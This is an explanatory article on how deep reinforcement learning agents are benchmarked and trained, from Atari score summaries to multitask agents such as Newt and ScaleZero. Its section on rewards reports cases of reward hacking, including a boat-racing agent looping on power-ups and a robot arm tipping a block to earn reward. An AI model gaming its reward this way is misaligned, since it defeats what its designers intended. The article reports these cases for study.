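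The mean, the median and the interquartile mean are all poor measures of breadth. If the agent's scores on the worst quarter of its tasks fell from 40% and 10% to zero, the median and the interquartile mean would not change, and the mean would only drop to 590%.

*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a capped mean for Atari, which counts any score above 100% of the human score as 100%. This prevents an enormous win in one game from making up for a failure in another. Without the cap, MuZero had a higher mean than Agent57, although only Agent57 reached the human score in every game.

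### Chance and the human reference

Two training runs with the same algorithm and settings can produce very different results, because the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves are random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and researchers usually train with a few seeds and average the results. In the example, if the agent scored 60% instead of 110% on one game with another seed, the median would fall from 100% to 80%. If it scored 140% on that game, the median would rise to 115%. The interquartile mean would range from 92.5% to 112.5%, which is narrower than the median's range but still wide for a change in one game.

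Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable estimate of the median takes roughly 50 to 100 runs. Few laboratories could do that many on the full benchmark. DreamerV3 needs 440 processor-days for one run of all 57 games, so 50 runs would take one graphics processor 60 years. Researchers can instead report the uncertainty, which takes less computation. They draw random samples from their existing runs, recalculate the summary for each sample, and publish the range of results next to the average.

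The human score also distorts the scale, and more runs don't correct that. The 4,000% in the example could come from a game in which random play earns 100 points, the reference player earned 110 and the agent earns 500. If a better player had earned 300, the same agent would score 200%, and the mean over the eight games would drop from 596% to 121%. If the reference player had beaten random play by twice as much in every game, all eight scores would halve. The median would be 50%, and the agent would beat the human in two games instead of four.

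DeepMind compared DQN with one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours, according to the 2015 paper on DQN. A score above 100% on that scale means that an agent beat a competent player who had practised little, but not necessarily the best players.

Human-normalised scores usually measure performance on games the agent trained on. To measure transfer, researchers usually run an agent in many unseen environments and count its successes, according to Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They object that this is resource-intensive and doesn't locate the mistake behind a failure.

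In one of their examples, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the start and goal shift by one unit from task to task. They train a network on successful routes from the first few tasks. Its output has to stay at or above zero in safe places, fall with every step towards the goal, and be negative in unsafe places. They then run a new agent on later tasks and count the places where its route breaks this pattern. Agents that broke it in fewer places also solved more of the later tasks. The method needs a family of very similar tasks and someone to supply successful routes, so it can pinpoint errors within a narrow range of tasks but can't compare performance across tasks as different as chess and Minecraft.

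### A score over every possible environment

Any set of games leaves out most of what an agent could face. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that includes every environment a computer could simulate. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a sum:

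Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score of the agent π. The sum runs over all environments μ (mu), and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in each, which is at most 1 by definition. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

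The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will tend to score well under this weighting.

In this formula, an agent is a rule that uses everything that has happened so far to pick the next action. Learning is therefore part of the agent, which starts each environment with no experience of it. The measure is closest to a test of algorithm reuse in which performance during learning counts toward the score. A network that has finished learning one game would do badly. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which is superb in one environment with a small weight and useless in nearly all the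 others. They argue that it would score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and acts at random 10% of the time.

The score cannot be calculated, because finding K for an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop, so the search may never finish. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

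Even as a definition, the measure is oddly weighted toward simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, while the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. An agent's performance in anything as complex as a modern video game would hardly affect its score.

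A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which matters little when K is large. But the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a language that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The language gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts exactly as the chosen agent would, but never gives any reward after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural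 one.

### No free lunch

A measure of generality can distinguish between agents only if it gives some tasks more weight than others. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, states that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems if every problem has the same weight.

The same thing happens in a tiny RL problem. An agent presses a button twice, choosing L or R each time, and each press earns 1 point or nothing. A task specifies whether each button earns a point on the first press, and whether each earns a point on the second press after L and after R. That makes six yes-or-no facts, so there are 64 possible tasks.

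Two agents each press L first. One presses L again if the first press scored a point and switches to R if it didn't. The other switches to R if the first press scored and presses L again if it didn't. Both average exactly 1 point over the 64 tasks, even though the first strategy looks sensible and the second looks foolish. The first press scores in half of the tasks. Whatever its result, the second press scores in half of the tasks that are still possible, so nothing the agent could have learned from the first press changes its average score.

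In four of the 64 tasks, each button is consistent, meaning it either always gives points or never does. The sensible agent averages 1.25 points on those four and the foolish one 0.75. The foolish agent makes up the whole difference on the other 60, so the sensible agent is the better learner only if consistent tasks count for more.

Useful general learning is still possible under the theorems, because the tasks people care about have far more regularity than a random sample of all possible tasks. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, credits the roboticist Pieter Abbeel with the point that deep RL only needs to solve tasks likely to come up in the real world. But the theorems do mean that every score of generality depends on a judgement about how much each task should count. The average over Atari games weights each of 57 games, most of them designed in the early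 1980s, at 1/57 and every other task at zero.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much this judgement can matter. They trained policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. Their agents learned from fixed recordings of behaviour, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error.

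The algorithm ACT came first over the 57 datasets for robot control and similar tasks. When the researchers drew 10 of those datasets at random, a different algorithm won about 25% of the time, and when they drew 20, about 15% of the time. By searching through random selections of 10 or 12 datasets, they also found some in which ACT won, some in which DT won and some in which BCQ won. The original paper on DT had tested it on 12 datasets in the same category. A researcher who picked this few datasets could name the wrong winner without meaning to favor any algorithm.

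### What the agent does not find for itself

Before an RL agent can learn, people have to turn a problem into observations, actions and rewards, and arrange for the agent to practise. This preparation is easy to miss in benchmark results because it happens before training, and a different group of researchers often does it.

People can remove much of a task's difficulty through the observations they give the agent. In the common simulated robot tasks, the agent receives the position and speed of every joint, so it doesn't have to work them out from images or noisy sensors. In games, programmers can pass the agent facts that a human player would have to read off the screen. Irpan believes that an early OpenAI program received such facts when it played Dota 2, a battle game normally played in teams of five. The program also played only the early part of the game, always as one character against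 a copy of that character, and bought items from a list that its programmers had fixed in advance.

The designer also chooses which actions an agent can take. In Minecraft, for example, DreamerV3 could craft an item in one step. An agent can combine its actions in new ways, but it can't add new ones to the list. For an agent doing AI research, the list would determine whether it could rewrite the training code or only adjust a few training settings.

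#### Rewards

Atari games have a built-in reward because each one keeps score. For most other tasks, someone has to write a reward function, and Irpan argues that it must capture exactly what the designer wants. In a boat-racing game, the reward gave points for passing checkpoints and for collecting power-ups. An agent learned to collect power-ups over and over because that earned more points than finishing the race. A robot arm was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one, and part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

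A reward can also fail when it seems to measure quality directly. Researchers at Salesforce used RL to train a program to summarise text, rewarding it for overlap with human summaries, which was measured automatically. It got the best score of any program they had trained, but its summaries were full of broken sentences, so they chose a different program. Rewarding only the finished task could avoid some of these problems, but it often leaves the agent with almost no rewards to learn from, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards and adjust their sizes by hand, as with the 12 milestones in Minecraft.

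#### Resets and simulators

Agents usually practice in episodes, so something has to return the environment to a starting state after each one. In a video game this takes one command. A robot that has fallen over or knocked its target off the table needs a person or another machine to set things up again. If the agent can do irreversible damage, one mistake may end its practice.

The environment also has to run fast, or in many copies at once. According to Irpan, the standard simulated robot tasks take between 100,000 and 10 million steps of practice. At 20 commands per second, 10 million steps would take a real robot almost six days nonstop, and a researcher would normally repeat this for several random seeds and many settings. A simulator makes this practice easy to get, but somebody has to build it, and its details affect what agents learn. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics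 through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a case where one algorithm with identical settings scored about 3,000 on a running task in one physics simulator and about 2,100 on the equivalent task in another.

### Settings and seeds

DQN has 16 hyperparameters and its descendant Rainbow has 25, not counting the choices that define the network itself, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024). Even three candidate values for each of DQN's 16 would give about 43 million combinations. Researchers usually keep most of the standard values and adjust a few important ones by hand.

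Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on this by comparing two average scores. The first is the average when someone picks the best settings for each environment separately. The second is the best average the algorithm can reach with the same settings in every environment. The algorithm's sensitivity is the difference between the two. Suppose settings A score 0.9 on a running task and 0.2 on a swimming task, and settings B score 0.6 and 0.7. Picking the best settings for each task gives an average of 0.8. The best single choice is B, with an average of 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.15. A paper that reported only the 0.8 would credit the algorithm with the improvement that came from a person choosing settings for each task.

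Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, in 4.3 million training runs on simulated robots. They tested versions that rescale observations, returns or other quantities, including some with techniques taken from DreamerV3. The versions that raised PPO's best scores also raised its sensitivity, and the others made little difference to performance, although researchers often expect such rescaling to reduce the need for tuning. The results suggest that adding one of these techniques isn't enough to make an algorithm robust, but they don't test DreamerV3 directly, because it combines the techniques with a different algorithm.

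A small set of tasks can hide how much an agent's performance depends on its settings. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues (2024) examined DQN's step size, or learning rate. DQN seemed insensitive to this setting on three classic control tasks that researchers often use together. Across a wider set of environments, no single value worked well in a majority of them, and some values that were good in one were bad in another.

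Scores often depend more on the choice of settings than on the random seed. Omi and colleagues compared the two sources of variation for each pairing of an algorithm with a dataset. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of pairings, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Many papers report several seeds for only one choice of settings, so they leave out what is often the larger source of uncertainty.

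Tuning also changed which algorithm looked best. With settings based on published recommendations, BCQ beat IQL, but IQL did better once Omi and colleagues had tuned both. On the Atari data, the best method was one of the simplest, which just imitates the better recordings. Earlier comparisons had often ranked plain imitation near the bottom. In the control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, so a modest search might make comparisons much fairer.

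The random seed can still determine whether an agent learns anything. Irpan trained an agent ten times with the same settings to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the easiest tasks in the field, and three runs failed. Irpan also reports results from Henderson and colleagues, who found that multiplying every reward by a constant could change performance a lot, although it doesn't change which policy is best. Different programmers' versions of the same algorithm also performed differently with the same settings.

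DreamerV3 and MR.Q reduced the number of settings people change for each task, but designers can still tune a single set of settings to a whole benchmark. A stricter test would freeze the algorithm and try it on tasks its designers had never used, like the dog and humanoid tasks on which DreamerV3 failed.

Training settings can also affect how well a policy transfers to a different environment. Kong and colleagues trained each of 9,600 policies in one of two physics simulators and tested it in the other. With the PPO algorithm, a higher discount rate tended to widen the gap between training and test scores. A designer who chooses settings by training score alone could therefore get a policy that copes worse with change.

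### How much practice the agents need

The standard Atari benchmark allows an agent 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. DeepMind's human tester had about two hours per game, so the agent gets more than 400 times as much practice. The human-normalised score does not account for this difference. Some newer tests count the actions an agent takes as well as whether it succeeds.

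The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. A person playing Montezuma's Revenge for the first time already knows that ladders are for climbing, that keys open doors and that a skull is probably dangerous. The network starts with random weights and has to learn even that the joystick controls the moving shape on the screen. It has only its 39 days of experience to learn from, whereas the human's two hours of play build on years of earlier learning.

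A smaller benchmark gives agents about as much practice as the tester had. It allows 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames, which comes to slightly under two hours. DreamerV3 and EfficientZero both averaged more than 100% there, much better than the algorithms of the 2010s. But these are means, so a few very high scores could have raised them even if many games stayed below human level.

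The amount of practice an agent needs may not matter much when practice is safe and easy to run. Agent57 needed 41 years of play for Skiing, but this harmed nobody, and running many copies in parallel kept the wait bearable. The amount matters more when every attempt requires a real robot, a patient, or a large computer. In AI research, a single attempt may be an entire training run.

### Irpan's critique and what came after it

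Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* in February 2018, a few months after AlphaZero appeared. It opens by saying that when people asked whether RL could solve their problem, Irpan usually told them it couldn't, and thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

Many of the complaints have come up already: rewards that produce the wrong behaviour, runs that fail by chance, and agents that learn only one task. Irpan calculated that Rainbow needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach a median of 100% on Atari, in games that most people pick up within minutes. Irpan also complained that RL often lost to methods that used knowledge of the problem. For example, an ordinary search program could easily beat DQN by using the Atari emulator to try out moves before choosing one. Irpan acknowledged that this comparison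 was unfair but said that someone who only wants a working system wouldn't care.

Later work answered some of Irpan's objections. Irpan wrote that learned models of the environment would solve many problems but were usually too hard to build from images. MuZero and DreamerV3 later learned such models from images. Irpan also doubted that any single exploration method would work everywhere. Agent57 came close to such a method within Atari, though it needed billions of frames and nobody has shown that it works as well elsewhere.

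The complaint about practical use is now the most outdated. In 2018, Irpan could find only two clear examples of deep RL in real products, both at Google. RL has since become a standard part of training language models. Irpan had suggested a similar approach, which was to train a system by another method first and then use RL for the final improvements.

A person still has to choose the reward in most tasks, and reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, remains a problem. Newer algorithms fail by chance less often, and all ten DreamerV3 agents in the Minecraft experiment found a diamond. But none of the retrained agents carry their skills to other tasks, because their designers never tried to solve that problem.

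Irpan also listed conditions that made success more likely: almost unlimited practice, a simplified version of the problem, an opponent that improves along with the agent, and a reward that is frequent and hard to exploit. Board games meet nearly all of these conditions. One piece of AI research, on neural architecture search, also met them to a surprising extent. An RL system proposed designs for image-recognition networks, and its reward was the accuracy of each network after training. Even a small improvement in a design raised the reward, and accuracy was what the researchers wanted.

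The system found a network design as good as the best by human experts after about 12,800 attempts, which Irpan considered very few for RL. But each attempt required training a network. If each had taken 7.7 days, as long as DreamerV3 trains on one Atari game, the search would have taken about 270 years on a single processor. The researchers also chose the available design options, the images and the measure of accuracy before the search began.

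## One network trained on many tasks

DreamerV3 needs 57 networks to play 57 Atari games. An agent with shared weights uses one network for all of them, and training looks for the single set of weights θ (theta) with the highest average return:

J(θ) = (1/K) × [J₁(θ) + J₂(θ) + … + J_K(θ)]

K is the number of tasks, and J₁(θ) is the expected return on task 1 for a network with weights θ. Separate training gives each task its own weights, so it involves K smaller problems with no trade-offs between tasks.

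With unlimited practice and perfect training, a separate network for each task would do at least as well as a shared network of the same size, because it could use the same weights. But practice is limited, so a shared network can do better if experience on one task reduces the practice needed on another. Whether it does depends on how much the tasks have in common and how badly they interfere with each other during training.

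### How tasks interfere

Suppose one network has to learn both the five-by-five board and the version in which square A carries a 10-point penalty. If the network receives only the agent's position, no policy can do well at both. An extra input that identifies the version lets the network choose different moves in each, but most of the weights still affect the agent's moves in both.

Training changes those weights in small steps. For each task, it uses a quantity called the gradient to find the direction in which a small step would improve the results fastest, and then it adds the directions together. Suppose a network has only two weights. Task 1 improves fastest if they change by (3, 1), and task 2 if they change by (−2, 1), so the combined step is (1, 2). A task's gain is the sum of each part of the step multiplied by the matching part of the task's own direction. Task 1 gains 3 × 1 +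 1 × 2 = 5, half of the 10 it would gain if it were trained alone. Task 2 gains −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0, instead of the 5 it would gain alone. The two tasks' directions are more than 90 degrees apart, which *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls a gradient conflict.

Unequal reward scales can make an agent get worse at a task it would otherwise only have failed to improve on. If task 1 gives ten times as many points, the errors in its estimated returns are about ten times as large, and with a squared loss like DQN's, task 1's direction grows to (30, 10). The combined step is then (28, 11), and task 2's gain is −2 × 28 + 1 × 11 = −45, so the agent gets worse at task 2. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, point out that larger rewards give a task priority in this way even though nobody chose to favour it.

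Tasks also differ in their inputs and outputs. A robot arm may need four numbers per action and a walking robot twelve. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, pad every observation to 128 numbers and every action to 16, and mark the unused ones so the agent can ignore them. This makes the formats compatible, but the same slot might hold a joint angle in one task and the position of a ball in another. For Atari games, they fill the 128 slots with the contents of the console's memory. They admit this is not ideal, because it limits what the network can carry over between games.

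Easy tasks can crowd out hard ones. Pu and colleagues trained UniZero, an agent in the MuZero family, on eight Atari games at once. It soon mastered Pong, but its score in Seaquest, a harder game, rose for a while and then collapsed as the output of many of the network's units fell to near zero. Such inactive units receive almost no corrections, so they tend to stay inactive, and the network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Pu and colleagues think this happened because the easy games' gradients overwhelmed those of the hard ones. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but a change to the network that reduced conflicts between the games' gradients also kept the units active and improved the scores.

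### Gato and Multi-Game Decision Transformers

The best-known early multi-task networks avoided most of these problems because they did not learn by trial and error. DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022), used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it processed all 604 of its tasks as sequences of symbols. It learned to predict the next action in a recording.

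Hansen and colleagues count more than 63 million demonstrations in Gato's training data. Most of those for games and simulated robots came from RL agents that researchers had trained separately for each task. Those agents had learned what earned rewards by exploring, and Gato copied their behavior. Its errors were measured the same way for every task, so a game with large scores had no extra influence.

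Gato therefore showed that one network can store hundreds of policies. Its breadth is not evidence that one network can discover those policies from reward, which matters if we want an agent to become good at something nobody can demonstrate. Hansen and colleagues also note that the quality of the demonstrations limits how good an agent like Gato can get.

Multi-Game Decision Transformers, published by Google researchers the same year, made some use of reward. The researchers trained one transformer on recordings of DQN agents learning to play 41 Atari games, including a lot of bad play. The network learned to predict both the action at each moment and the return that followed. When it played, the researchers steered it towards actions that went with high returns, so it could do better than the average recording. But it learned only from the recordings, so agents that were each trained on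 a single game had again done the exploring.

### Making shared training work

Nauman and colleagues aimed to train shared agents from their own practice, without demonstrations. Their method, BRC, combines task embeddings, a way of evening out rewards, and a very large network for estimating returns.

A task embedding is a short list of numbers that the network receives along with each observation. Each task has its own list, which training adjusts together with the network's weights. In BRC, tasks with similar robot bodies ended up with similar embeddings. The usual alternative gives each task its own output layer on top of a shared network. Embeddings worked better at every network size Nauman and colleagues tried.

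For the same purpose, Hansen and colleagues use written instructions, which a pretrained language network turns into numbers. The instructions raised the average score on their 200 tasks from 0.37 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. They helped most where observations don't reveal the task. In RoboDesk, for example, a robot arm sits at the same desk whether it should open a drawer or push a button. Pu and colleagues found little lasting benefit from embeddings in Atari, probably because the screen already shows which game it is.

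BRC puts rewards from different tasks on a similar scale by dividing them by the highest return the agent has reached so far in each task. Two games with best returns of 20 and 20,000 then both have a maximum return of 1. BRC also expresses each prediction as probabilities over a fixed set of values, much as DreamerV3 does.

Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of the three ingredients on nine humanoid tasks and attributed about 60% of the improvement to the large network. Ordinary networks performed worse as they grew, but BRC's network rescales its internal signals and has shortcuts around groups of layers, which keep training stable. With this design, gradient conflicts became rarer as the network grew. Agents trained on one task stopped benefiting from larger networks at about 64 million weights, while the shared agent was still improving beyond 250 million.

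A mixture of experts divides part of the network between tasks. In ScaleZero, Pu and colleagues' modified version of UniZero, some layers contain eight specialised blocks and one shared block. A small component called a router sends each input to the shared block and to one of the specialised ones. If inputs from Pong and Seaquest go to different specialised blocks, corrections for Pong don't change Seaquest's block. Pu and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit on gradient conflict in such a layer, and this limit falls as the tasks have fewer blocks in common. But when two tasks have no specialised blocks in common, neither can benefit from what the other's blocks learn.

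On the eight Atari games, this helped more than any other change the researchers tried. Adjusting the gradients directly to reduce conflict made each training step take about 40% longer and gave inconsistent results. Another version of ScaleZero stops practising a task once its score passes a set threshold. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this version matched separately trained agents with 28.5% less practice than the standard ScaleZero needed, though the researchers had to choose the thresholds.

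### Newt on 200 tasks

Hansen and colleagues' benchmark, MMBench, has 200 tasks in ten groups, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and 27 Atari games. Their agent, Newt, learns a world model that predicts the next internal state, the reward and the later return. To choose an action, it generates 512 sequences of three actions, estimates their returns with the model, and repeats this six times with new sequences near the best ones. It then takes the first action of the resulting plan.

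Newt practises all 200 tasks and learns from reward, but it also learns from demonstrations. To produce these, Hansen and colleagues first trained 200 separate agents with an algorithm called TD-MPC2, which took about 1,300 hours on one graphics processor. They then collected 10 to 40 demonstrations per task from the agents. Newt trains on the demonstrations before it begins to practise, and they make up half of its training data afterwards.

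Comparison with the same separate agents directly tests the effect of sharing one network across tasks. The practice figures in the table are totals over all 200 tasks, so 100 million steps means 500,000 per task.

| Group | Tasks | Newt, 20 million steps | Separate, 20 million | Newt, 100 million | Separate, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 21 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| DMControl Extended | 16 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
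| Meta-World | 49 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ManiSkill3 | 36 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MuJoCo | 6 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| MiniArcade | 19 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Box2D | 8 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| RoboDesk | 6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OGBench | 12 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Atari | 27 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| All | 200 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

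After 20 million steps, Newt was clearly ahead of the separate agents in DMControl and ManiSkill3 and slightly ahead in two other groups of tasks. After 100 million steps, it was behind in all ten groups. The separate agents reached a score of 0.80 when they trained for a billion steps in total. They had no demonstrations, so Newt's early lead may come as much from the demonstrations as from sharing one network across tasks.

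Newt lost much more in some domains than in others. It kept about 90% of the separate agents' score in ManiSkill3 but only about 31% in MuJoCo and 38% in Box2D. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari are too unlike the others to benefit much from joint training. The objective may also contribute, because the six MuJoCo tasks make up only 3% of the average over 200 tasks, and poor results there lower that average very little.

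Part of Newt's shortfall may come from its algorithm. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q, which makes predictions but doesn't plan, on the same 200 tasks. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten task groups after 10 million steps and was still ahead overall at 50 million.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that Newt-style agents benefit mainly from the internal features that prediction produces. In a separate experiment with PPO on single tasks, enlarging the network helped little or not at all without prediction training, and adding that training improved the results at every size. They also removed MR.Q's prediction training and the part of the network it shapes, then tested what was left on four of the groups. It did worse than the full MR.Q in three but still matched or beat Newt in all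 four, so prediction helped MR.Q but can't be the whole reason for its lead over Newt. Both agents share their weights across tasks, so MR.Q's lead shows that Newt can be improved on, but not that sharing beats separate training.

### Many tasks for one body

Sharing has a better chance when all the tasks use the same robot. A humanoid that has to walk in one task and crawl in another needs different actions from the same position, so the policies can conflict. But pushing off with the left leg has the same physical effect in both tasks, so a model of the body's movements can learn from both without contradiction. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, turn this into an estimate of the practice needed. If D is the practice it takes to learn the physics, R is the practice it takes to learn one task's reward, and there are K tasks, then

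separate learning: K × (D + R)

shared world model: D + K × R

Suppose an agent needs 900,000 steps to learn the physics and 100,000 to learn each task's reward. Nine tasks then take 9 million steps if learned separately and 1.8 million with a shared world model. This is an ideal case because it assumes the agent has to learn the physics only once, but a humanoid that has only practised walking has learned little about what happens when its hands and knees are on the floor. Liu and colleagues also assume that sharing saves no steps for agents without a world model. That is too pessimistic, because BRC has no world model and still gained from sharing.

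EZ-M is an agent that looks ahead with a learned model, as MuZero does. It was tested on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid that include running, climbing stairs and getting through a maze. It either solved or had the best score on 7 of 9 tasks without hand control and 10 of 14 with it. EZ-M has 16 million weights, while the version of BRC it was compared with has a billion. BRC did better at a difficult sitting task, possibly because EZ-M's model has trouble predicting what happens when body parts touch each other.

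Liu and colleagues also trained EZ-M on one, four or nine of these tasks with the same total number of steps, and compared the averages on the same eight tasks. Training on more tasks gave better results. Nauman and colleagues found the same with BRC. When they increased the number of humanoid tasks from three to six to nine, scores on the original three rose, and they rose most with the largest networks.

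EZ-M keeps a separate memory of past steps for each task. This prevents tasks with large rewards or easy movements from filling most of the training batches at the expense of harder tasks. EZ-M's gains depended on this separation, which mattered more than any other component Liu and colleagues removed in their tests.

### Who gained in ScaleZero

ScaleZero is a harder test of sharing because Atari games have different rules, pictures and goals. Pu and colleagues trained one agent on 26 games and compared it with 26 separate UniZero agents. They report these human-normalised scores:

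| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero agents | 38% | 21% |
| One shared UniZero | 31% | 16% |
| One shared ScaleZero | 39% | 16% |

ScaleZero's mean was only one point higher than the separate agents', and its median was five points lower. A few large gains can raise the mean even when many games get worse. For example, if one game rose by 100 points and 14 others fell by 5 points each, the mean over 26 games would still rise by about a point. Similarly, the mixture of experts raised the shared agent's mean from 31% to 39% but left its median at 16%, so it did little for a typical game.

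Pu and colleagues attribute the lower median mainly to a few games that are unusual or hard to explore, such as Private Eye. But if those games were already near the bottom, some games near or above the middle must have scored lower too.

On 18 simulated control tasks, unlike on Atari, ScaleZero had a lower mean than the separate agents (770 against 787) but a higher median (887 against 875). Pu and colleagues emphasise the mean for Atari and the median here, in each case the figure that favours the shared agent. ScaleZero did worse on 11 of the 18 tasks, better on five and equally well on two. Its median was higher partly because different tasks fell in the middle of its scores, including a walking task on which it scored 909 and the separate agent scored 955. Neither the mean nor the median shows how many tasks gain from sharing, so a fair comparison has to look at each task.

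Sharing one network didn't save computation here either. ScaleZero took about 48 processor-days to learn the 26 games (about six days on eight processors), while the separate agents took about eight processor-days in total. The shared network was much larger than any one of the separate networks, although it had only about a third of their combined weights.

### When more tasks help

Extra tasks are most likely to help when they involve the same body, the network is large, and the agent gets little practice on each task. The humanoid results support the first two conditions, and Newt's early lead in some groups fits the third.

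However, a shared body isn't enough for one network to match separate agents. All 49 Meta-World tasks use the same robot arm, and Newt still scored 0.50 there, against 0.70 for separate agents. Nauman and colleagues report that BRC matched or beat separately trained versions of itself, including on Meta-World and Atari. Their largest network had about 50 times as many weights as Newt's, and they trained on one or two benchmarks at a time, while Newt trained on ten groups of tasks together. BRC's better results could come from the larger network, the narrower mix of tasks or the algorithm, and nobody has yet changed these one at a time to separate their effects.

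The evidence for a benefit is much weaker when tasks have little in common. Besides ScaleZero's near-tie, *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) reports a mean score of 110.4% for one agent on 26 Atari games, slightly below the 114.2% for 26 separate models. The shared agent needed only half as many weights.

One network can therefore learn many tasks from reward and retain the skills for all of them. But on a typical task in a mixed collection, a network trained only on that task, with the same amount of practice, usually does at least as well. Adding closely related tasks may help an agent learn one difficult skill, but adding unrelated ones may make it worse at that skill.

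## Agents on tasks they were not trained on

A network that plays 26 Atari games has practised all 26. To see whether what it learned helps elsewhere, researchers test it on tasks they kept out of training, either immediately or after limited practice.

These tests vary widely in how much they change. Some use a new level, some a new mode of the same game, and some a new game with familiar controls. The hardest also require the agent to work out rules unlike any it has seen. This order is only approximate because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a new mode can change the rules substantially, while two different games may share controls and objectives.

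The source of an agent's skill also matters. Agents trained by reward learned what works by trial and error, while agents trained by imitation learned to copy recorded behavior, usually people's.

### New levels

OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, released in 2019, has 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. Researchers train an agent by reward on a fixed set of levels, then test it on new levels from the same program. With a few hundred training levels, agents in almost every game scored much better on those levels than on new ones. An agent that plays the same levels thousands of times can learn which button to press beside a particular rock, which is useless when a new level puts the rock somewhere else. Training on more levels makes this memorising harder. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the training levels.

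Training on a small set of boards is sometimes enough for agents to improve on new ones. In *Witness* (2026), agents trained by reward on a fixed set of interactive puzzle boards also improved on different boards with the same rules, and the gap in performance between the two sets did not widen with further training. The researchers concluded that they didn't need more boards and could concentrate on varying the rules. Their model could already complete a few boards before this training began, which may be why it didn't need thousands of them.

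### New modes

Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty settings. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these to test transfer in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN on the ordinary version of four games for 50 million frames, then ran it on nine changed versions without further training.

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road as often as possible. DQN scored about 31 on the ordinary version. In another mode, the vehicles look the same but some speed up and slow down, and the same policy scored 15.8. A new network trained only on that mode scored 29.9. A strategy of moving up and avoiding the cars would work in both modes, so DQN had apparently learned something more specific.

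The table shows five of the nine versions. The "One button" column gives the score for pressing the best single button throughout. The last column gives the score for a network that trained on the ordinary game, with some precautions against memorising, and then trained further on the changed one.

| Changed version | Old policy, no practice | One button | New network, 50 million frames | Old network, 50 million more frames |
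|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, varying speeds | 15.8 | 7.5 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
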